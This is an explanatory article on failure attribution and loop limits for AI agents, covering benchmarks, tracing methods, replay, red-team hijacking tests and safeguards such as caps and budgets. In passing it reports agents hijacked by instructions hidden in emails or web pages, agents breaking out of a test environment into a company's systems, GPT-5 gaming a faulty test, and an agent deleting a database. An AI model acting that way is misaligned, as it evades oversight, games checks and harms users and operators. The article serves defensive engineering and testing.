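Fixing a failed agent requires failure attribution, which means identifying the step that caused the failure and, in a team of agents, the agent that took that step. A conventional program usually reports an error at the point where it breaks, but an agent can fail without any error message. In an example from *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), an agent misreads its instructions in the first step, and nobody notices until the agent falls into an infinite loop. The log then contains hundreds of steps that look wrong, but the first step, which caused the failure, looks reasonable.

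### The decisive-error rule

Researchers mostly use a rule from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the study that introduced a benchmark called Who&When. The rule starts from a failed run and imagines replacing one wrong action with a correct one. Everything before that action stays the same, and the later steps adjust. If the run would now succeed, the wrong action is a decisive error. When several actions qualify, the rule selects the earliest. With $Z = 1$ for a failed run, $Z = 0$ for a successful one, and $\tau^{(t)}$ for run $\tau$ after the correction of step $t$, the decisive step is

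$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

The rule works well for stored mistakes. When the agent mistook cents for dollars at step 3, a later correction could also have fixed the report, but the rule attributes the failure to step 3, which is where a developer should look.

It is less clear how to handle a run with two unrelated fatal mistakes, because correcting one leaves the other in place. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the smallest set of steps whose joint correction would make the run succeed. The rule also can only assign fault to an agent and a step, and a missing cap on a loop is neither. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns fault to a component, which may be the model, the scaffold, the environment or the program that grades the result.

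Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents answering research questions. An algorithm built the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and the longest has 130 steps. Three experts labelled the decisive error in each run, which took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled those by discussion. They labelled the runs by reading logs and checking websites, so a label is an informed opinion about what would have happened if that error had been corrected.

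### How often software finds the right step

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could do the experts' job. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for finding the exact step was right in 14.2%. Random guessing would have averaged about 21% and 12%, so the methods were much better than chance at finding the agent but hardly better at finding the step.

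Later methods do much better. The table gives results on all 184 runs. The figures for guessing and FALAT are averages of the published results for the two groups of runs, weighted by group size.

| Method | Model | Correct agent | Exact step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | None | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Whole log in one prompt, as in 2025 | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| FALAT, June 2026 | MiniMax 2.5 | 67.5% | 39.7% |
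| DuoTrace with an earlier method, August 2026 | Qwen3.5-plus | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| DeFA, October 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The rows use different models, so small differences in their scores aren't very informative. But the second and last rows use the same model, and the exact-step score is almost three times as high in the last, so most of that improvement came from better ways of searching the log. A newer model with the simple 2025 prompt was still barely better than guessing at identifying the step that caused the failure.

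At best, FALAT identified the right agent in 68.0% of the short runs and the right step in 46.0%. On the Magentic-One runs, its best results were 73.0% and 29.1%. Even DeFA picks the wrong step almost half the time, so a developer should treat its answer as a place to start reading. The tools are more reliable for finding patterns across many runs. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods correctly identified which Magentic-One agent made the most decisive errors across all its runs.

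### Tracing an error back to its source

A simple judge picks the step that seems most wrong, which in a loop is often not the step that caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem downstream contamination. A plausible but incorrect tool argument sets off error messages and failed retries, and a scorer that rates each step separately picks the last retry as the cause. FALAT and DeFA both address this by working out which steps depend on which.

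FALAT searches in four stages:

1. It writes down how the task ought to go, using the task description, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer. It ignores the steps in between, so that the agent's own mistaken reasoning does not influence this expectation. It then flags steps that depart from it.
2. It labels the connection between each pair of flagged steps. The later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error. The earlier one may also lead nowhere.
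3. It keeps the three strongest candidates and asks whether correcting each would have produced the right answer.
4. It compares the winner with the two steps on either side, in case a neighbour is a better explanation.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents DeFA, which first builds a graph of the whole run. Some links come from the format of the log, such as a tool request and its result, and others from the meaning of the steps, such as a calculation that uses a number from an earlier step. DeFA then marks suspicious steps, traces each one's sources and effects through the graph, and has a model use these traces to choose the decisive error.

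In one Who&When run, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking table at step 12, a second compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The table correctly listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent replaced it in the top ten with the film below it. DeFA and the experts both identified step 16 as the source of the error, although the wrong answer first appeared at step 19.

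Loops can make this kind of tracing blame the wrong step. The method of Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues takes each step's own error score and adds a weighted average of the scores of later steps that depend on it. Suppose a wrong tool argument scores 2 and the three retries after it score 3, 3.5 and 4. If every retry depends only on the wrong argument, that argument gains the retries' average of 3.5 and has the highest total, 5.5, against 4 for the last retry. But each retry in an agent's loop also has the earlier failures in its input. If each retry depends equally on all the steps before it, the second retry has the highest total, 7.5, and the wrong argument gets only 5.3. These totals give the later steps' scores full weight, but in this second case the wrong argument doesn't have the highest total at any lower weight either.

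FALAT has a different weakness with loops. It discards a step that repeats an earlier one, unless the repeat introduces a new error. This is sensible for finding the source of a failure, but if an agent sends the same wrong payment many times, the discarded steps did most of the damage. The benchmarks do not penalise this because they record only whether a run failed, so a wrong answer after five steps counts the same as one after a thousand.

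### Longer runs are harder to diagnose

Loops also make logs longer, and accuracy in finding the step that caused a failure tends to fall as runs lengthen. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 found the exact step in 38.9% of the short Who&When runs and 19.0% of the longer Magentic-One runs. The two groups also differ in their agents and tasks, so length may not account for the whole gap. The original Who&When study had found the same pattern, with all three of its methods close to 0% on runs of 93 to 130 steps.

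The August study's remedy, DuoTrace, is a filter that runs before the judge. A small neural network learns what successful runs look like, scores each step of a failed run by how unusual it is, and passes the most unusual 20% to the judge with their immediate context. The filter kept the experts' chosen step in 91% of the Magentic-One runs and improved exact-step accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points across six methods. The researchers acknowledge that it can miss a failure that resembles normal behaviour. Albergotti's Codex agent would be a hard case, because reviewing data is a normal step and only the number of reviews was unusual.

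Logs in the Who&When dataset have a median length of 2,400 tokens, according to Raj and colleagues, who collected 50 failed runs from modern agents with a median of 286,000. They found that a model tends to settle on a plausible cause before it has read enough of such a long log. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.471 to 0.608 out of 1 when it was asked to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hadn't read. Asking it only to reconsider raised the score to 0.479.

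The same prompt often made results worse on short runs, because the model had already read nearly everything and more rounds mostly led it to abandon correct answers. The tool meant to diagnose the self-review problem therefore has that problem too.

Human investigators also need several passes through the record. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators recovered more than 70,000 messages and files. Raj and colleagues note that each pass through this record turned up evidence that earlier passes had missed.

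### Five identical attempts and three different verdicts

Even with a complete log and a perfect reader, some failures can't be traced to a single step. Suppose an agent may make up to five attempts at a task, each with an independent 30% chance of success, and all five fail. The attempts are alike, so a fair method should assign them equal blame.

One natural method is to blame each step for how much it lowered the run's chance of success. Before the first attempt, that chance is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 0.83.

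| Point in the run | Chance that the run succeeds | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first attempt | 0.83 | |
| After one failure | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| After two failures | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| After three failures | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| After four failures | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| After five failures | 0 | 0.30 |

If a failed attempt is blamed according to how much it lowers the chance of eventual success, its blame depends on how many attempts are left. With a success chance of $p$ per attempt and a cap of $n$ attempts, failure number $k$ lowers the chance of eventual success by $p(1-p)^{n-k}$. The last attempt can therefore get more than four times as much blame as the first, only because no attempts remain after it. With no cap, the chance of eventual success stays at 1 after every failure, so no attempt gets any blame, however much the attempts cost in total.

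The decisive-error rule gives the opposite answer. Success on any of the five attempts would have saved the run, so all five are decisive errors and the rule selects the first.

A third method compares the expected result of each action with the agent's average result in the same situation. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, this difference is called the advantage of an action. Here the agent did the same thing each time, so every attempt has an advantage of zero and the failures are bad luck. This seems the most sensible conclusion, because the real problem is the 30% success rate rather than any single attempt.

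*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the advantage with little compute. The method compares how likely an action is under the trained model with how likely it was before reinforcement learning, and gives a higher score to actions that training made more likely. On Who&When, it came close to the exact-step accuracy of a method trained specifically for the task. It scores only the model's choices, so it cannot detect a fault in the scaffold.

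### Fifteen wrong payments

Many of the failures in earlier sections needed both a mistake by the model and a loop that repeated it. Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice and uses the wrong bank details. The invoice still shows as unpaid, so the scaffold has the agent try again with the same details. Without a cap on attempts, 15 wrong payments go out before someone notices, while a cap of three would limit the number to three. If the agent uses the right details, the first payment settles the invoice and the loop ends.

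| Number of wrong payments | Cap of three attempts | No cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right bank details | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong bank details | 3 | 15 |

Correcting the model's error would have prevented all 15 wrong payments, and adding the cap would have prevented 12 of them. These figures add up to 27 because the 12 payments that happened only because of both faults are counted twice. One investigator could correctly report that the model caused all the harm, and another that the missing cap caused 80% of it.

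The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, removes the overlap. It introduces the faults one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each adds to the result.

| Order in which the faults appear | Added by the model's error | Added by the missing cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's error first | 3 | 12 |
| Missing cap first | 15 | 0 |
| Average | 9 | 6 |

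The shares now add up to 15. If a capped loop makes $a$ wrong payments and an uncapped one makes $b$, the model's share is $(b+a)/2$ and the loop's is $(b-a)/2$. The loop's share never reaches half, however many payments it makes, because a missing cap does no harm here unless the model makes a mistake. Researchers have already used Shapley values to divide blame among agents in a team, but the scaffold can be one of the parties too.

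These shares do not show which fault to fix first. If the model gets the details wrong on a fraction $q$ of invoices, the expected number of wrong payments per invoice is $15q$. Halving the model's error rate reduces this to $7.5q$, while adding the cap reduces it to $3q$. The cap is the better fix, although the missing cap has a smaller share of the blame. It also limits the damage from unanticipated mistakes.

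### Replaying a run from a chosen step

All of these calculations assume that someone knows what would have happened without a given fault. Replay is one way to find out. A tester restores the files, databases and programs to their state at a chosen step, changes one thing, and lets the agent continue. The tester might replace a wrong action with a correct one, remove the earlier failures from the history, or cap the loop. The tester also continues the run from the same point with no change, as a control.

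Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history needs to be tested by running the agent with that history changed. Someone who only reads a finished log can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that tends to occur alongside it. For example, hard tasks produce both more retries and more failures, so a count of failed runs that contain loops does not show that the loops caused the failures. Continuing the same run with and without the repeated attempts in its history would directly test whether they contributed to the failure.

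One replay proves little, because the model's output varies. If the unchanged run succeeds 30% of the time, a single success after a correction could easily be luck. If the correction raises the success rate to 50%, a tester needs about 90 continuations with it and 90 without it to meet the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). Checking every step of a 50-step run this way takes 9,000 continuations. A correction that raises success from 30% to 90% would take fewer than ten of each to detect, so replay works best for errors that nearly always ruin a run.

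The restored state also has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a simple program in place of the model, in simulated environments where tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies matched the original in every saved field, but their continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 matched.

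Simpler checks, such as comparing the restored copies with each other or comparing final scores, would have missed the problem. The copies always agreed, and the scores never differed, probably because the program kept retrying until its tools worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not measured whether such differences change a real model's behaviour.

Replay is harder outside a test environment. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent can't take back an email or a deletion to try the same step again. Replaying Gupta's lost-file run would need a copy of his computer that included the folder the commands started from. Companies that host models may not offer a way to reproduce a response exactly. Huo and colleagues find that current testing tools provide little support for replay. Developers can make replay easier by saving the environment before each action and testing against simulated services.

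### Repeated steps count as one piece of evidence

People often count harmful steps to estimate how a model tends to behave. In a loop, this can overstate both the model's tendency and the certainty of the estimate.

Suppose a test consists of 20 runs of 50 steps each, and 60 of the 1,000 steps are unsafe. The unsafe rate is 6%, and if the steps were independent, its 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 7.5%. But suppose all 60 unsafe steps come from two runs, each of which went wrong at step 21 and repeated the same act until the end. The test then contains two separate failures. The share of runs that went wrong is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%.

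The average rate of unsafe acts per step, 6%, is also misleading because it combines two different situations. Across all 20 runs, the agent took 942 steps with no earlier unsafe act in its history, and two of them (0.2%) were unsafe. After the first unsafe act, every step was unsafe. The model rarely starts such behaviour but does not stop once it has started, and these two problems need different remedies.

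A common formula for grouped data makes the same point. If $n$ steps in a run have correlation $\rho$ with one another, they carry as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent steps. With 15 wrong payments and a correlation of 0.9, this is 1.1. For a judgement about the model, the 15 payments are close to a single observation. For the company that has to recover the money, they are still 15 payments.

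### What repeated attempts did to a hijacking test

This affects red-teaming, the deliberate testing of a system for harmful behaviour. Red-teamers often test for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent carries them out. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a study of such attacks, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the institute repeated its attacks, according to *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which sells tools to AI developers. The company concludes that tests with a single attempt understate the risk, because real attackers can try many times.

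The rise is large but smaller than independent attempts would produce. If every attack had a 57% chance on each attempt, 82% would succeed within two attempts and 92% within three. Attacks probably vary, with some working almost always and others almost never. If a fifth of them never work and the rest succeed 71% of the time, the average success rate is 57% after one attempt and about 78% after three, and it never exceeds 80%. Testers therefore cannot predict the success rate for many attempts from the rate for one, and have to measure both.

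If a tool fails and the loop makes the agent reload a page containing hidden instructions, the attacker gets another attempt without doing anything. The institute's figures do not measure this directly, because they cover repeated attacks rather than retries within a run. In a retry, the agent has its earlier response in its history, which could make it more suspicious or more likely to continue.

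Larger tests can find rarer failures. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later helped to analyse a public hijacking competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, an average of about 19,000 per model. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries would succeed about 19 times in that many attempts, but a test with 100 attempts would miss it about 90% of the time.

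Counts of successful attacks also need a baseline. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied ActBench, a set of 24,000 agent safety tests. Of the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% reached the agent through an online service's response, but so did 84.6% of the attacks in all classified tasks. After adjustment, they found no clear difference between routes. Similarly, a report that 80% of unsafe acts happened during retries means little unless it also gives the share of all steps that were retries.

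### A red-team test that varies the loop

Most tests fix the loop settings and vary the model or the attack. The settings affect the results too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that raising the cap on the computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Zhong and colleagues' comparison of one coding submission with several did something similar for cheating. A test of harm in loops could work like this:

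1. Choose tasks in which an attempt can fail for a lasting reason, such as a broken tool, a missing permission or a wrong test. Use simulated services that record every action.
2. Run each task with one attempt, with three, and with no limit on attempts. Keep the model, prompt and tools the same.
3. Count retries by the model as well as retries by the scaffold. Otherwise, an agent with "one attempt" can still loop on its own.
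4. Put a high spending limit on the unlimited runs for safety, and report how many reached it.
5. Report harmful acts per step, harmful acts per run, and the share of runs with at least one harmful act.

The third figure in item 5 matters because the first two can hide differences between kinds of loop. The table shows these figures for the three patterns of risk from the first section. Each agent has a 2% chance of a harmful act on its first attempt, and Agent C's risk rises by one percentage point after each failure. The task always fails, each attempt is one step, and the unlimited runs stop after 50 attempts. Each cell gives the results for one attempt, three attempts and no limit.

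| | Harmful acts per 100 steps | Harmful acts per run | Runs with any harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A, a fresh risk each time | 2 / 2 / 2 | 0.02 / 0.06 / 1.0 | 2% / 6% / 64% |
| Agent B, repeats its first act | 2 / 2 / 2 | 0.02 / 0.06 / 1.0 | 2% / 2% / 2% |
| Agent C, rising risk | 2 / 3 / 27 | 0.02 / 0.09 / 13 | 2% / 9% / over 99% |

The three agents look identical when each gets a single attempt. Agents A and B also have the same harm per step and harm per run in every setting, and differ only in the share of harmful runs. Agent A harms many users once or twice, while Agent B harms a few users up to 50 times each. A cap helps with both, but a check for repeated actions would help only with Agent B. Only Agent C's harm per step rises, which indicates that failure itself is making the agent behave worse.

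Comparing one attempt with three takes nearly 400 runs of each to tell 2% of runs from 6% reliably, while a few dozen are enough to tell 2% from 64%. A team with a small budget should therefore first compare one attempt with unlimited attempts to learn whether the loop matters. It could then test a cap of three to find out how much protection that provides.

Testers can also vary the model's error. If they run the invoice task with correct and incorrect bank details, each with and without a cap, they get all four numbers in the payment table from real runs. They can then calculate how much of the harm comes from the model and how much from the loop, without having to blame a single step.

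## Which limits would have stopped these cases

The common limits on agent loops count different things, so a run can stay well within one of them while going far past another.

### Step caps and what happens at the cap

A step cap ends a run after a set number of rounds. LangChain's *Graph API overview* gives the default cap in LangGraph, called the recursion limit, as 25 super-steps. A super-step is one round of the framework's scheduler, shared by all nodes that run in parallel. The ready-made agent in LangChain's *create_agent* runs on LangGraph and loops until the model requests no more tools, so the recursion limit applies to it too.

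In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, the developer nirgi asked why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls finished under a limit of 50. According to a reply, each model call takes one super-step, but tool calls that the model requests together share one, so the run probably used 33 to 35. By the reply's formula, a plain agent that makes $N$ model calls uses $2N$ super-steps, so a limit of 25 allows about 12 model calls, with any number of tool calls in each round.

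That gap is large if the accounting agent's calls branched. A LangGraph program in which every call starts two more could make 16,383 calls in fourteen super-steps without reaching the default limit. Stopping it would require a separate cap on how many calls can run at once.

| Software | What the cap counts | Default | What happens at the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | Super-steps | 25 | The run ends with an error |
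| LangChain's ready-made agent | Super-steps, plus model calls or tool calls if the developer adds those caps | 25 super-steps | The run ends with an error, though the optional caps can end it normally |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns, each a model call and any tools it requests | 10 | The run ends with an error, or returns an answer the developer prepared |
| Anthropic's agent kit, which runs Claude Code's loop | Steps or money | No cap | |

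The OpenAI figure is for version 0.6.0 of the kit and comes from Tessl's *Core agents*, a third-party copy of its reference pages. Defaults can change between versions, so developers should check the default in the version they have installed. CrewAI also caps iterations, with a setting called `max_iter`.

Stopping a run with an error at its turn limit can lose finished work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer on OpenAI's forum could not retrieve the last tool result after a run hit the limit. Catching the error and trying one more round raised the same error again. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a handler that returns a final answer instead of raising the error. The example handler returns a fixed sentence asking the user to narrow the request, so a developer who wants the partial work has to add it. With LangGraph, a developer can save the state after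 every super-step and resume the run from the last saved state with a higher limit.

When a tool reaches LangChain's optional cap on tool calls, LangChain by default blocks that tool and lets the model keep using the others. An agent that responds to failure by trying something else may then use a tool the developer worries about more.

A cap also has to be set where the deployment will apply it. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, a developer called rkauf reports raising the limit to 100 in the program's code. The new limit worked on rkauf's own machine, but the deployed copy still stopped at 25. This mistake only made the program stop early, but a deployment that ignored a lowered limit would be more dangerous because the program could run longer than intended.

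### Retry caps, growing delays and shared budgets

A retry cap limits how many times software repeats a failed request. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* gives the defaults for LangGraph's retry policy, which developers switch on for individual nodes. The policy allows three attempts in total, waits half a second before the first retry, and doubles the wait each time up to 128 seconds, with some random variation.

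With three attempts, the waits add up to only 1.5 seconds, so nearly all the protection comes from the cap on attempts. Growing delays matter more when there is no cap. If an agent had to wait like this after every failed correction, the tenth attempt would come more than four minutes after the first, and later ones would be 128 seconds apart. That allows at most about 36 attempts in an hour, which would cost about $120 at the accounting agent's average price per call, instead of $50,000.

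LangGraph's policy would not have imposed those waits on the accounting agent, because it covers only repeats of a node that raised an error. If a tool returns its error to the model as text, the node has succeeded, and whatever the model tries next is a new action. The scaffold would have to apply the delay to the model's own attempts.

The policy also doesn't retry many errors that are unlikely to go away, such as Python's type errors. For common web request libraries, it retries only when the server reports an error on its side. This matches Google's advice never to retry a request that cannot succeed.

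When several layers retry, their attempt limits multiply. *Retry semantics*, part of the documentation for an open-source agent project, describes two such layers. The software that contacts the model provider makes three attempts, and then Temporal, a system that restarts failed work, runs the whole operation again, with three more attempts. The project advises developers to set Temporal to one attempt for model calls, so that only one layer retries.

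Alternatively, the first request can carry a shared budget of $B$ retries that every layer draws on, so at most $1 + B$ attempts reach the bottom. In Google's example of three layers that each make up to four attempts, a shared budget of three retries cuts the worst case from 64 attempts to 4. But every layer has to read and update the same counter, which is hard when the layers come from different companies, so giving all the retries to one layer is usually simpler. In either case, the scaffold also has to count the model's own repeats.

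### A money limit for each run

In a 2026 Microsoft post, the developers of TokenOps, an open-source cost control system, argue that a monthly budget can't stop a runaway agent because the cap takes effect only after someone has added up the month's spending, by which time the run has finished.

This is too strong as a general claim, since the post's comparison lists several products that check a budget before letting a request through. But those products count spending by access key, user, team or similar unit, and a run may be only a small part of that. Suppose a team has a budget of $10,000 a month and normally spends $6,000. A runaway agent can use the entire $10,000 on the first day, and then everyone else's agents stop until the next month. Budgets for each key, user and team, which the security company Forcepoint recommends in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, reduce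 the amount a runaway agent can spend, but it can still use up a budget that other runs share.

Delayed spending figures make this worse, because a loop can overspend by its rate of spending multiplied by the delay. The accounting agent spent more than $800 a minute, so a budget limit checked against hour-old figures would have allowed the whole $50,000.

TokenOps puts a thin layer of code around each model call and tool call. The code labels every call with its run, reads what the run has spent so far, and adds the true cost to a shared ledger afterwards. It also estimates the worst case for the next call, and allows the call only if

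$$\text{spent so far} + \text{cost of the input} + \text{cost of the longest allowed reply} \le \text{limit}$$

Suppose a run has a $2 limit and has spent $1.90. The next prompt costs 5 cents, and the longest allowed reply would cost 20 cents. The total would be $2.15, so TokenOps either shortens the allowed reply to 5 cents' worth or stops the run.

At about 80% of the budget, the budget limiter switches to a cheaper model, shortens the prompt, or tells the agent to answer with what it already has. At the limit, it refuses every further call until a person resumes the run. Unlike Anthropic's suggested "stop after 20 turns" clause, neither step depends on a model's judgement.

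In the first version, a research agent passed its findings to a summarising agent that ran as a separate process, and the two were meant to share a $2 limit. Each process kept its own count starting from zero, so together they could spend $4, and the program still passed every test. Fifty subagents with the same fault could have spent $100. The bug was fixed by keeping a single count that all the agents read and update.

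Even a shared count can be slightly out of date. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy, which is fast, and updates the shared ledger after each call. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a network round trip each time. Calls already in progress can also add spending after the limit takes effect. If the accounting agent had between 42 and 125 calls running at once, those alone would have cost roughly $140 to $410 past that point, unless the ledger had reserved money for them when they started.

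TokenOps's makers report 27 trials with two agent systems, browser-use and MetaGPT. Average spending per run fell from 6.8 cents without any control to 1.4 cents, a drop of 79%. The number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. These results make it plausible that TokenOps controls spending, but they don't show that it beats a simple cap, because the comparison was with no control. Any limit on spending also makes runs more likely to finish under it. The post doesn't report whether the answers were correct or how often TokenOps stopped a run that should have continued. Switching to a cheaper model could have made some answers worse.

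### Keys that make a repeated payment harmless

An idempotency key lets the service that receives a payment recognize a repeated request and avoid processing it twice. A spending limit on model calls doesn't prevent duplicate payments, and a retry cap doesn't help much because the first retry may already be the duplicate.

Agents in Li's experiments sometimes left the key out or changed it, so the scaffold should create the key, and the model should not be able to alter it.

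Developers can make the same mistake in code. A LangGraph retry reruns the whole node, and LangChain warns that this does not guarantee that external actions happen exactly once. If the node creates a random key each time it runs, the service treats each attempt as a new payment. The key should come from something that stays the same across attempts, such as the invoice number.

A cap of three attempts would have cut the 15 wrong payments in the earlier example to three, and an idempotency key based on the invoice number would have cut them to one. But the service might also treat the corrected payment as a repeat, so someone would probably have to issue a new key for it.

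*Fault tolerance* includes an example payment step that retries up to three times after a connection error, without a key. The example charges nobody, but a developer who copied the pattern could charge real customers twice. LangGraph's policy also retries timeouts by default. If a service doesn't accept keys, it is safer to switch off retries for that step, as AWS's *Retries for Lambda durable functions* recommends for actions that cannot be safely repeated.

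### Noticing a lack of progress and calling a person

The no-progress detector in TokenOps checks whether the same action and result keep repeating. If they do, it adds a correction to the model's input, then stops the run if the repetition continues.

LangGraph's idle timeout sounds similar, but it catches requests that hang. It cancels a node that shows no activity for a set time. By default, every model token and tool call counts as activity, so a loop that keeps producing them doesn't trigger the timeout.

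A developer can change the setting so that only a signal from the program, called a heartbeat, resets the clock. If the accounting agent's program had sent a heartbeat after each reconciled record, with a 30-second timeout, the timer would have gone off after about $420 of failed corrections. A retry policy with LangGraph's default settings retries after a timeout, so it would then have restarted the node twice, bringing the total to about $1,250.

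Under a handover rule, the system asks a person for help after a set number of failures. It should count failures per task rather than per identical request, or an agent that varies its corrections will never reach the limit. The count also has to continue when a planner starts new executors on the same task. In LangGraph, the natural place for a handover is the error handler, which runs once a node's retries are used up and can send the run to another node that contacts someone.

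Pausing for a person's answer can cause an agent to repeat an action. When a LangGraph node pauses this way, it restarts from the beginning once the answer arrives, so it repeats anything it did before the pause. If a node emails a supplier and then asks for approval to continue, the supplier gets two emails. Asking for approval before sending the email, or putting the approval request in a separate node, avoids this.

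The wording of a refusal matters too. OpenAI's kit lets the developer write the message the model receives when a reviewer rejects a tool call. In its example, the user has asked to delete a production database, and the message tells the model to ask for confirmation or propose a safer alternative. A bare "rejected" would give the model less reason not to try deleting the database another way.

### The cases against the limits

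In the table, a limit "prevents" the harm if it would have removed at least nine-tenths of what followed the first error, and "reduces" it if it would have removed less. The step caps and spending limits are set slightly above what the job normally needs. The retry cap allows three attempts at the same request, and the handover comes after three failures on the same task. The detector catches repeated calls and a lack of finished work. The marks are estimates because the published accounts leave out most of the technical details. They also assume that each limit covers the repeating path.

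| Case | Step cap | Retry cap | Money limit per run | No-progress detector | Idempotency key | Check of the result | Handover to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting agent's $50,000 bill | Reduces | Nothing | Prevents | Prevents | Nothing | Nothing | Prevents |
| Albergotti's Codex bill | Reduces | Nothing | Reduces | Prevents | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| One contract reviewed 1,000 times (doubtful story) | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |
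| Payment sent twice after a lost reply | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Prevents | Reduces | Nothing |
| Gupta's missing files | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Prevents | Nothing |
| Lemkin's deleted database | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| GPT-5's wrapper that fooled a faulty test | Nothing | Prevents | Nothing | Prevents | Nothing | Nothing | Prevents |
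| Wrong address in 15 supplier emails (invented example) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Claude's simulated shop | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Reduces | Nothing | Prevents | Reduces |

For the accounting agent, the step cap is rated only "reduces" because nobody knows whether the agent's calls branched. The retry cap is rated "nothing" because the agent varied its corrections, but if retries in lower layers multiplied its requests, a shared budget would have saved a lot. The money limit is the safest choice for this agent because it covers all of these possibilities, provided the ledger includes every charge.

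Gupta's run was short and showed no failures, so limits on steps, retries or spending would not have triggered. The scaffold should check the new folder's full path before the first move, because a model is unlikely to request a check if it has treated its last command as successful.

Lemkin's row has no useful entry because a single command can delete a database. To prevent that, the agent must either lack permission to delete or need a person's approval before running the command. In the supplier email case, the agent also needed to ask the user which address was right before any of these limits would have taken effect.

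The GPT-5 row describes one run. Most of the cheating in that experiment happened even with a single submission, so a cap on submissions would help much less on average than the row suggests.

### What the limits cost

A low step cap also ends good runs. Suppose one run in 1,000 gets stuck in a loop, and 5% of good runs need more steps than the cap allows. The cap then ends about 50 good runs for every loop it stops. If each good run costs $2 to redo, that adds up to about $100, which is worth paying to stop a loop that would have cost $50,000 but not one that would have cost $5.

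Developers tend to respond by raising the cap. In *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*, a user called UK59 reported hitting the default of 25 in October 2025, and a reply gave code to raise it to 50. LangChain acknowledges that complex programs may reach the default naturally, and its sample code for raising it uses 1,000. With the 10,000-token start and 2,000 tokens per step from earlier, a limit of 25 allows about 12 model calls and 252,000 input tokens, while a limit of 1,000 allows 500 calls and about 255 million input tokens. Raising the cap 40-fold therefore makes the worst case before caching about 1,000 times larger.

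LangChain even rejects any limit below 25 in its coding agent package because it says a lower one would break valid runs. The reply to nirgi's question suggests a reasonable compromise, with caps based on what the product needs, such as 15 model calls and 60 tool calls, and a step limit of 200 purely as a backstop.

A no-progress detector can stop an agent that is only waiting. Suppose an agent starts a two-hour data export and checks on it every five minutes. It will see "still running" 23 times. A detector that stops a run after five identical results would end this one after 25 minutes, even though nothing is wrong. The scaffold can avoid this by waiting in ordinary code and calling the model again only when the status changes or a deadline passes, which also saves 23 model calls.

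Handovers use up people's attention. If an agent handles 10,000 records a day and 1% of them reach the failure limit, someone has to review 100 requests a day. At five minutes each, that is more than eight hours of work, and the reviewer may start approving requests without reading them. Grouping failures with the same cause would help, since one corrupted data source can produce most of a day's requests.

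A cap can also cause a duplicate by leaving work half finished. If an agent pays an invoice on its last permitted step, it never marks the invoice as paid, and the next run may pay it again unless the payment carries a key based on the invoice number.

LangGraph 1.2, released in May 2026, can stop a run after the current super-step and save a checkpoint from which it can resume, according to LangChain's *Changelog*. This avoids interrupting an action midway, but undoing what the run has already done requires recovery code. In an example from *Fault tolerance*, a program reserves stock for an order, the payment fails, and an error handler records the failure and moves the order to its final step. A real shop's handler would also have to release the stock.
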